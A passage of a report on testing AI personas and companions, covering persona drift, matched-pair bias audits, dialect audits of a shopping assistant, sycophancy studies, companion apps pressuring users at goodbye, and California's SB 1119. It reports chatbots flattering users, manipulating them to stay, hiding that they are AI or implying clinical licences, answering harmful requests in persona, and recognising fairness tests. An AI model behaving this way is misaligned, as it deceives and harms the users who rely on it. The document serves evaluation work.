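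Assigned personas can drift in the opposite direction, back to the default. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models fictional characters to play for more than 100 rounds. The characters faded, especially when users asked for help with tasks. At first, models with personas were more likely to answer harmful requests than the same models without them, but they became safer as the characters faded. Testing only the first reply would therefore have overstated this risk here, but understated it in Lu and colleagues' emotional conversations.

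Researchers have not settled why drift happens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. The same review cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions across many of the 23 models it tested. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably reset the drift, so shortening the conversation may not help.

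Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. It cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. A retailer that rents a model usually cannot use capping because it has no access to the activations. A companion platform that has access may find that capping also makes characters such as a pirate sound more like an ordinary assistant.

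Tests of AI companions need long conversations. Deng and colleagues had 102 people use role-play companions for a week and found that harmful content seldom appeared at the start of a day's conversation, first appearing on average between 13% and 46% of the way through. Every group of users felt better after talking with mentors and supportive friends, but the most vulnerable group felt slightly worse after talking with romantic companions. Participants chose their own characters, so some of this difference may come from differences between the people who chose each role.

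### The case against testing every persona

The best argument against testing every persona is cost, since no companion platform could afford a week-long study of every character its users create. Personas' average effects are also often small. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in agents' behavior than the persona did.

Sampling can reduce the number of tests needed. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen combinations of persona and wording for each text, out of a possible 135. Deng and colleagues suggest that providers test a broad range of roles and that platforms test the prompts and memory settings they use, reusing existing automated attack tests. A platform could test common types of character thoroughly and sample the rest, with extra attention to romantic roles and popular characters.

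Small averages are a weaker argument because they can hide large failures. Gemma 2 refused only when it had a persona, and GPT-4o-mini had a perfect score on race but scored 70 on appearance. The story around a task also matters, which is a reason to test the persona doing its real job, since a general test of the model would use different stories.

It is harder to know how long a test result remains useful. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 57 personal attributes, such as risk tolerance, in seven pairs of small open models, where each pair was a model before and after further training. They measured how much changing one attribute shifted a model's preference between two answers, then calculated how training strengthened or weakened that shift.

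Zhou and colleagues found that, for two of the seven pairs, these patterns reliably improved predictions on new questions compared with assuming that training had changed every attribute's effect by the same proportion. But when patterns from one pair were applied to another, with only their overall strength adjusted, they predicted worse than that assumption in 40 of 42 cases.

Measuring the effects again after rewording the prompt also worked better than reusing the old pattern in all six pairs the study tested. The old results often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, changed. The study used small models choosing between two answers, so it cannot show exactly how much a rewording would change Robin's answers, but it shows that some edits matter more than others.

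### When to test again

A new model calls for the fullest retest, even if the persona and product name stay the same, and so does a new method of creating the persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a conscientious, agreeable persona could be among the safest when set by a prompt and the least safe when set by altering the model's activations. Adding memory also calls for a retest, because even harmless memories can weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests for this by sending the same harmful requests with and without such memories.

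| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything |
| Persona set by training or activations instead of a prompt | Everything, starting with harmful requests |
| Reworded instructions or a new tone | Bias, refusals and accuracy |
| Memory added | Harmful requests, with and without memories |
| New task or tool | Realistic examples of the new work |
| Longer conversations | Replies late in a conversation |
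| New examples or country in the prompt | A small sample, then more if the results differ |
| New picture, with the same text sent to the model | Nothing about the model's answers |

These triggers apply whether or not the law requires a new assessment. The tests need to vary both the user and the persona, because a persona that behaves well on average can still treat some customers worse than others.

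A retest can be fairly small. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with reworded prompts, 64 new questions per attribute were typically enough to beat reusing the old results. To test new instructions that give Robin a warmer tone, Alder & Finch could run a set of old refund requests through the old and new versions, several times each, and check whether the decisions changed.

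## Testing whether users are treated alike

Testers use matched-pair audits to check whether a persona refuses one group of customers more often than another, which a single conversation cannot show. The paired conversations differ only in a cue to the user's group. Economists have long used this method to study employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

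Recent audits of language models mostly find small or undetectable differences when only the name changes. Dialect and phrasing can matter much more, so an audit that varies only names may miss the customers a persona serves worst.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that deployers should run rigorous fairness tests because they are closer to users than providers are. Alder & Finch, the fictional retailer, has knowledge its model provider lacks, such as how its customers describe a broken coffee machine.

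### Setting up the pairs

The tester starts by choosing an outcome to compare. For a service agent, this is usually a decision, such as whether Robin approves a refund. For an adviser, the tester measures something in the advice itself, such as the salary it suggests asking for or whether it recommends seeing a doctor. Companions are harder to test because a fair comparison requires two invented users with the same history over many conversations, and a way to score qualities such as condescension.

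Test cases must also allow the outcome to vary. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a pilot in which each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so the pilot could not have revealed any bias in their ratings, and the researchers removed the patient's rating from the cases. For the same reason, Robin's test requests should include borderline cases, such as a return on day 31. Old customer messages with the personal details removed are a good source.

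The two versions of a request should differ only in the cue. A name is easy to swap, but rewriting a complaint in another style can change its facts. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite financial complaints in 36 styles and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of the sampled rewrites, and the other in 11.7%.

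Testers also need several names for each group, because a model can react to one name in particular. In Young and Matthews' study, the model Gemma 3 rated other people's pain an average of 0.13 points higher than a White man's on a ten-point scale when the White man was named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher when he was named Todd Walsh. Testers who used only Greg Baker would have mistaken the model's reaction to that name for a pattern about White men.

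The tester sends each version in a fresh conversation, with the same order details and policies, and repeats some requests unchanged. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some decisions change even when the request doesn't. The rate of these changes is the noise floor. When Young and Matthews reran identical prompts with named patients, the model Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16% of pairs. Changing the patient's identity as well raised the figure only to 19%. Without the reruns, a tester might have attributed the whole 19% to bias.

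An audit that finds no difference may be too insensitive to detect one. To rule this out, the tester includes a positive control, a change that ought to affect the outcome. Priest had a model add a documented bank error to some complaints and make others look like the customer's own mistake. The gap between these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest gap between writing styles, depending on the system. If Robin's approvals did not change when a customer attached proof of a fault, equal approval rates would be weak evidence of fairness.

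### A worked example with 2,000 pairs

Suppose Alder & Finch takes 2,000 different refund requests and sends each to Robin twice, once with a name from one set and once with a name from another. The results look like this:

| | Approved under second set | Refused under second set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved under first set | 1,510 | 90 | 1,600 |
| Refused under first set | 60 | 340 | 400 |
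| Total | 1,570 | 430 | 2,000 |

Robin approves 80% of requests under the first set of names and 78.5% under the second, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the adverse impact ratio, which is 0.98 here. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, and Robin's ratio is well above that.

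Robin would also pass if it approved only 64% of requests under the second set, a gap of 16 points, so the rule is a weak test for refunds. Even in hiring, smaller differences can count as adverse impact, as Priest notes. The ratio also depends on how common the outcome is. One model in Priest's study awarded money in about 9% of complaints, and a gap of 0.47 points between education levels gave a ratio of 0.947. That ratio looks worse than Robin's 0.98, although Robin's gap is three times as wide.

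McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce the gap. It ignores the 1,850 pairs in which both versions got the same answer and uses only the 150 in which the answers differed. If names made no difference, these should split roughly 75 to 75, like coin tosses, but they split 90 to 60. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

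If names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 70 audits, which is a p-value of about 0.014. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one qualifies when considered on its own.

But the retailer probably compared more than two sets of names. Suppose it made 20 comparisons, covering several groups and types of product. If Robin treated everyone alike and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The p-value of 0.014 is above this threshold, so it is no longer statistically significant.

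Researchers often use less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the next smallest with 0.05 / 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Under that method, Robin's result could still count if, for example, five of the other comparisons also had p-values of 0.015 or less.

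Robin may still be unfair even though the gap did not meet the corrected threshold. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points. Over 500,000 requests from customers with names like those in the second set, a gap of 1.5 points would mean 7,500 more refusals than at the first set's rate. Across the interval, the number of extra refusals ranges from about 1,500 to 13,500.

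The best next step is to repeat this one comparison with new requests. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and about 2,600 new pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points. To claim that Robin treats both groups alike, the retailer would need an equivalence test. The retailer would choose the largest gap it considers harmless, say one point, and show that the plausible range for the true gap lies within that limit, which the present results would not do.

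These calculations assume 2,000 separate requests. Sending 20 requests 100 times each would also produce 2,000 pairs, but would reveal little about requests outside those 20. Young and Matthews treated each medical case as one observation, however often they repeated it. With only six cases, there are 64 possible combinations of positive and negative differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 64, or 0.031. That is too large to be significant after correction for seven comparisons.

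### Fair averages, unstable decisions

The 1.5-point gap reflects only the net difference of 30 refunds. Robin gave different answers in 150 pairs, of which 90 favored the first set and 60 favored the second. A customer who was refused a refund in one of those pairs is no better off because another pair went the other way.

Priest measured both problems using Americans' complaints about financial companies. The language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money, as did Jev, a system that gives a probability for each option. On 1,000 complaints that Priest set aside for the final test, writing styles typical of older, college-educated and better-off people did slightly better. No gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point.

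Individual decisions were less steady. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. With GPT-5-mini, nearly 23% of complaints did not get the same decision about money across all 36 versions. Most of this variation was unrelated to users' groups. For Jev, writing-style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions, while the choice of rewriting model explained almost half.

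Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it did not make individual decisions detectably more stable in either system. A majority vote over three rewritten versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements only from 4.1% to 3.6%. A company that adds a rewriting step therefore needs to repeat the audit and report the group gap and the individual instability separately.

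### Names, from ChatGPT to pain relief

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) was the best-known early audit by a provider. Researchers generated answers to the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It also analyzed patterns across millions of real requests, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

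Answers were equally accurate whatever gender or race the user's name suggested. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas with older models. Requests to write a story produced them most often. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's ratings more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the figures for race are less reliable.

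OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes comparing the model's answers with male and female names on more than 600 prompts, chosen because they often led GPT-4o-mini to give biased answers. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This estimate is rough, because prompts that exposed an old model's weaknesses may not be ten times harder for a new one.

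Pain relief is a harder test of fairness because American patients from racial and ethnic minorities have long received less of it than White patients, and models learn from text written in that health system. Young and Matthews gave models descriptions of patients of four races and two sexes. Some descriptions stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested them with a name, sometimes with pronouns. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same condition.

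The researchers first tested four models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, using six cases such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. No difference in pain ratings or strong-opioid recommendations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than the White man.

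On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of ten, which is strong evidence that these models rated pain alike. The evidence on opioids is weaker, partly because the study of six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Among the clinician's cases, nine of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly have been offered one more often.

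The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White man received the high dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Turning on DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning reduced how often it offered opioids by 9 to 13 percentage points. A model that overprescribed to everyone equally could therefore pass a hospital's fairness audit.

Young and Matthews did not register their plan in advance. They also used one prompt with a fixed answer format, so a conversational health adviser might behave differently. Running the larger models on commercial services cost only $14.68 in total, so a small retailer could afford at least the model fees for this kind of audit.

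### Amazon's Rufus and dialect

Varying the user's dialect, unlike varying the name, changes the words that the persona has to understand, so it is closer to what happened to Denise, whose coffee machine "just went cold". In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the same mobile app that customers use. The method needs no cooperation from the company, so outside researchers and customers can use it too.

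The researchers collected questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote these in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, using grammatical rules that linguists have documented. The researchers kept the standard American version for comparison. They then made every question less formal in stages, first removing the capitals, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality.

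An answer counted as "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked access to the information, and as incorrect if it got the facts wrong or failed to point to the relevant part of the product page. Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in those two dialects and in African American English. Typos made the problem worse.

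Much of the trouble came from one grammatical feature. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108). When otherwise identical questions left it out, the error rate was 69% (25 of 36), because Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Amazon could fix this quality-of-service harm without knowing any customer's race.

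Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus, using GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt they found online but could not verify. The copy matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, and with it they could test 1,620 prompts automatically. The copy had no access to Amazon's product data, so they could not use it to measure wrong answers. A retailer that tests a simplified copy of its own agent would have the same problem, and would miss a faulty document search like Robin's.

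The audit shows worse service for text with certain grammatical features, which is not quite the same as worse service for Black or Singaporean customers, because real customers mix dialects and many write differently to a machine. Multi-VALUE also changed the prompts more for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the researchers discarded and regenerated them. The researchers would prefer to recruit speakers of each dialect, which costs more.

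### Do different cues give the same answer?

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether names, dialects and explicit statements of race can be used interchangeably to measure bias. The researchers used 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. They signaled that a user was Black or White, and male or female, through a name, earlier conversations with the chatbot or an explicit label, and used African American English as a further cue to race. The correct answer never depended on race or gender.

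The choice of cue affected the answers more than the group did. When the same type of cue signaled race, responses to Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. When different types of cue signaled the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favor Black users with one cue and White users with another, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. The same happened for gender in eight of nine combinations.

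Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit using only one cue, such as the user's name, would get the direction of racial bias wrong 32% of the time and the direction of gender bias wrong 23% of the time. These figures assume that the direction most cues agree on is correct, which it may not be. On race, dialect departed from the majority direction in six of the nine combinations and conversation history in five, while names rarely did. With so many prompts, even a tiny reversal can be statistically clear.

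A cue can also affect a model's answers even when the model does not infer the user's race from it. When asked to guess a writer's race, the small model OLMo 2 never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models tested. It was apparently reacting to the language itself. This suggests that removing names and other personal details from requests, as companies sometimes do to prevent bias, would not protect a customer whose grammar the system handles badly.

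Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately. For Robin, that would mean separate audits of names, dialects and limited fluency in English. Averaging the results could hide a failure on dialect behind good results on names.

### Can the test itself create the result?

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated another reason why audits disagree. Martin Lukk had found that models favored minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients to see first). They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using names as the only cue to race and gender.

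The reversal did not appear, and none of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. The study could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

The order of the list had at least as much effect as race or gender. The candidate at the top gained 0.11 places on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, a measure of how much the rankings normally vary, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference is uncertain enough that position may not matter more. Other format changes, such as rewording the instructions or having the model submit its decision through a tool, made no detectable difference, so the paper's title claims more than its results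 support.

The models also recognized some of the tests. They ranked four identical applications under different names as equal, and when asked the purpose of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties do not prove a hidden racial preference. They suggested a fairness test only 2% of the time when the applications varied in quality, and never when given a single application. Robin's testers should therefore send the two halves of each pair in separate conversations, as real customers would.

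An extra experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran showed how easily an audit can find bias that isn't there. After they reworded their instructions, they seemed to find a large penalty for Black-sounding names because their schedule had given those names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White-sounding names. The penalty disappeared when both groups had the same applications.

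The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names and found little difference in treatment, and Tonneau and colleagues also found little when they used names. A name-only audit is easy to pass and provides almost no evidence about how a system treats dialect. Testers can settle part of the dispute in their own setting by planting a known bias and checking that the audit detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a ranking difference of 0.50, their audit measured 0.48, but it could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

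### Voice agents and accents

All of these audits used typed text. A voice agent can also mishear the customer. Suppose Robin answers the phone and mishears one digit of a caller's order number. It finds no matching order and refuses the refund, even though its refund rules are fair.

To test for this, Alder & Finch could ask several speakers of each accent to read the same requests over an ordinary phone line. Using several speakers, like using several names, makes it less likely that testers will mistake one person's mumbling for an effect of accent. Many voice systems turn speech into text first, and testers can score that step with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They should also compare the refund decisions, because losing the word "not" may reverse a request, while losing "please" is harmless.

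Accent refers to pronunciation, while dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary. Having every speaker read the same script isolates accent. Letting speakers explain the problem in their own words tests both, but makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o analyzes how well the model handles speech from different groups, but a provider's results cannot cover a retailer's product names, phone lines and background noise.

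### Languages other than English

The tools for testing dialect are best developed for English, and Multi-VALUE works only in English. But Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, cited by Tonneau and colleagues, reported in 2025 that language models also discriminate against speakers of German dialects.

An English audit may not work as designed once it is translated. In Spanish, a woman who says she is tired writes "cansada" and a man writes "cansado", so changing only the name could make the message contradict itself. French and German writers must also choose between a formal and an informal "you", which adds a cue that the English version lacked. Native speakers should write the paired messages, or at least check them.

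A retailer also needs to compare how its software handles complaints in different languages. If Alder & Finch's policies exist only in English, the software might not find the page on faulty goods when a customer complains in Spanish. Sending the same complaint in both languages and recording which page the software finds would show whether a worse answer in Spanish came from the search or the model.

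### The law on sensitive data

A matched-pair audit can use invented customers, so it does not require anyone's real ethnicity. But it cannot show how actual customers fare, because they differ in what they buy, how they write and whether they give up. To compare real refusal rates between ethnic groups, Alder & Finch would need to know each customer's ethnicity, which a homeware shop normally has no reason to ask. Guessing ethnicity from names introduces errors, and the guesses may also count as sensitive data.

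The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Most refund agents and companions are not high-risk, so their makers could not use the exception.

The Digital Omnibus widened that legal basis to cover bias detection and correction in AI models and systems more generally. According to Orrick, using sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the company must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. It must also replace identifying details with codes, control who has access, limit sharing and delete the data promptly. So a company will usually have to consider a matched-pair audit with invented customers before it uses real people's records.

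The amendment permits this testing but doesn't require it, so any duty to test must come from another law. A company that never looks for bias avoids the cost of these safeguards and the risk of finding something it would have to fix. Alder & Finch could reduce the burden by recruiting volunteers who will state their ethnicity or first language and send Robin test requests in their own words. Their messages would be closer to Denise's than anything a dialect program produces, though volunteers are not a perfect sample of the company's customers.

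## Risk assessments and audits of companions and advisers

A companion might make every user equally dependent, or an adviser might flatter everyone into the same bad decision. A matched-pair audit cannot detect these harms because it measures only differences in how users are treated. Testers instead run whole conversations, often with another AI model playing the user, and grade how the companion or adviser behaves over time.

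Such tests can show that a product flatters its users or pressures them to stay, but are much worse at predicting whether a particular person will come to depend on it. From July 2027, California will require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a companion. But the law sets no pass mark, and the outside auditors will mostly check a company's procedures rather than test the chatbot themselves.

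### Simulating a relationship

Milo is a fictional companion that asks each evening how the user's day went. To find out whether Milo encourages dependence, a tester invents a user, such as a 19-year-old who has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. The tester plans events in her life, such as a quarrel with her sister and a dinner invitation from a colleague. A second language model, called the simulator, plays the user and exchanges perhaps 30 messages with Milo. The tester then starts a new session for the next evening, with Milo's memory switched on.

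The tester decides in advance what counts as a failure. When the user mentions the invitation, Milo might encourage her to go or suggest she spend the evening at home with Milo. Repeating the scenario shows how much the results vary by chance, and running it with a second user who has plenty of friends shows whether Milo treats lonely people differently.

A fixed script would be cheaper, but it soon stops making sense because the user's messages can't respond to what the companion says. If Milo persuades the user to phone her sister, the script might still have her complain in her next message that they haven't spoken. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, criticizes fixed cases for this reason, as well as simulators that follow a prompt without adapting to what the companion does.

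The choice of simulator can also change the result. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over many turns, paired three assistants with three simulators of increasing strength. Sycophancy rates varied little between simulators. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 38% to 42% of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67% to 72%. But on a second set of scenarios, which measured a different kind of failure, all three assistants failed much more often with stronger simulators. A companion that passes with one simulator should therefore be tested with at least one more.

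Simulated users cannot become lonely or attached, so these tests measure a companion's behaviour but not its effects on people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, participants talked every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used none. The title gives the main finding. Studies like this are the best evidence about relationships, but they take so long that a company that changes its model every month would have replaced the tested version before the results arrived.

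### Grading the conversations

Signs of dependence are easy to miss in a sample of single messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 conversations between adults and companions on Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviors linked to emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm to the relationship was much rarer and did not follow from any single behavior, so a count of these behaviors can justify a closer look but does not measure harm.

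Having people read every conversation is expensive, so companies use language models as graders. In the same study, open models from the Gemma, Kimi and GLM families detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily in at least one configuration. This is a best-case result, because a company has to choose its configuration before it sees new conversations. Examples of some behaviors came from only a few users, so graders may do worse on other people's conversations.

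Small grading errors add up over a long conversation. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 50 harmless messages is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At a 5% error rate, the chance is about 92%. A grader that looks accurate on single messages can therefore be useless for deciding which conversations went wrong.

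Model graders may also favor text from models in their own family, as *CompanionBench* warns. *FIGS* used a single GLM grader for its simulator comparison, including for conversations with the assistant GLM 5.3. Because the comparison changed only the simulator, it could not show whether the grader favored GLM 5.3. Testers can use graders from several model families and have people check a sample of conversations, including some that every grader passed.

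Human graders are slow, can find the material distressing, and disagree about when kindness becomes flattery. A companion's warm manner can also hide poor support. In *CompanionBench*, models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom overall. A tester who gave each conversation a single score for "being a good friend" could easily miss this.

### Sycophancy in advice

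*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, compared answers from 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with people's answers to similar questions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure is often misquoted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, applies it to deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior alone. In fact it also covers everyday advice. Cheng and colleagues used three sets of prompts:

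| Prompts | How often models affirmed the user's action | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 48% more than people | People affirmed it 39% of the time |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 51% of the time | Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% of the time | None |

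These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, that left only about 1,400 of the replies to the 6,560 harmful statements, so the share of all replies that openly endorsed a harmful action was probably closer to one in ten. But the measure also misses implicit agreement, such as helping with a plan without commenting on it.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic model left people about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation, so they could not show whether anyone later failed to apologize.

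Their participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use the model again, so a company that relies on user ratings will tend to favour sycophantic models. In an experiment with written scenarios, it made no significant difference whether people thought the advice came from a person or an AI. Telling users that they are talking to an AI, as every companion law requires, is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

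A tester can check an adviser for sycophancy by keeping the facts fixed and changing what the user wants to hear. Suppose a user asks a pension adviser about investing in a friend's restaurant. One version of the user is thrilled by the idea, one is doubtful and one has no opinion. The adviser should assess the risk in much the same way for all three. In later turns, the user can insist without offering new evidence, and the tester counts how often the adviser gives way. The user should be right in some cases, because otherwise an adviser could pass by disagreeing with everyone.

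For personal advice, testers can also count how many replies consider anyone besides the user. In an earlier version of the Stanford study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

### Pressure to stay

An obvious time to test a companion is when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into types of manipulation, such as telling users that they were leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer without them.

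| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave when they say goodbye. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user in all of them, and only the apps' replies were real. Each goodbye came after four exchanges, so the audit did not test how a companion behaves after six months.

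De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this pressure keeps people chatting by having 1,161 adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

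Curiosity and anger, rather than guilt, explained why people stayed, and some wrote back only to object. But the participants had met the companion that day and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Reports from Replika users suggest that guilt may well matter more to someone leaving a companion after two years.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that some companies exploit users' goodbyes on purpose. Their audit cannot establish intent, because a model trained on human dialogue might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for it. The user feels the same pressure whether or not it is intended, and the company can still measure it. Milo's testers could say goodbye early in a conversation, late in one and just after a painful confession, and record whether Milo accepts the goodbye the first time.

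### Claims to be human or licensed

A false claim to be human is easier to grade than dependence, because a reader can usually tell whether the persona made one. The hard part is provoking the claim, since a persona that answers "Are you an AI?" truthfully in its first message may answer differently in character or after an hour of intimate conversation. Testers should therefore ask at several points and in several ways.

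Professional roles make models less likely to disclose that they are AI. In a 2025 study, Alex Diep gave 16 open models personas and asked about the source of their expertise. On the first question, the models disclosed that they were AI 31% of the time when playing a financial adviser and 3.5% of the time when playing a neurosurgeon. As with other persona effects, the results varied widely between models.

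Testers should also look for statements that imply the AI is a clinician without mentioning a license, such as "I see this a lot in my practice." Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using words that imply a health care license. Bans like this one and Colorado's do not improve the advice, so the company has to test the advice separately.

A test that finds no failures is strong evidence only if the sample is large. If a persona makes no false claims in 300 independent conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, an estimate that comes from a statistical shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, about 10,000 of every million conversations would contain a false claim.

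### Adam's Law, step by step

California's SB 1119 is the first major American law to make this kind of testing part of releasing a companion. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *A Victory for Children*, calls coaching by ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 190, which differs in important ways from the version the Assembly committee analyzed in July.

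The company must first determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it bars children, it must publish how it checks ages but does not have to do the risk assessment. An adults-only Milo would therefore be exempt from the testing rules, no matter how dependent its users became on it.

From July 1, 2027, a company that lets children use its companions must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified one. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the companion functions or performs, as replacing the underlying model often would. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so a platform with millions of characters would not have to assess each one separately.

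The assessment covers four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of the companion:

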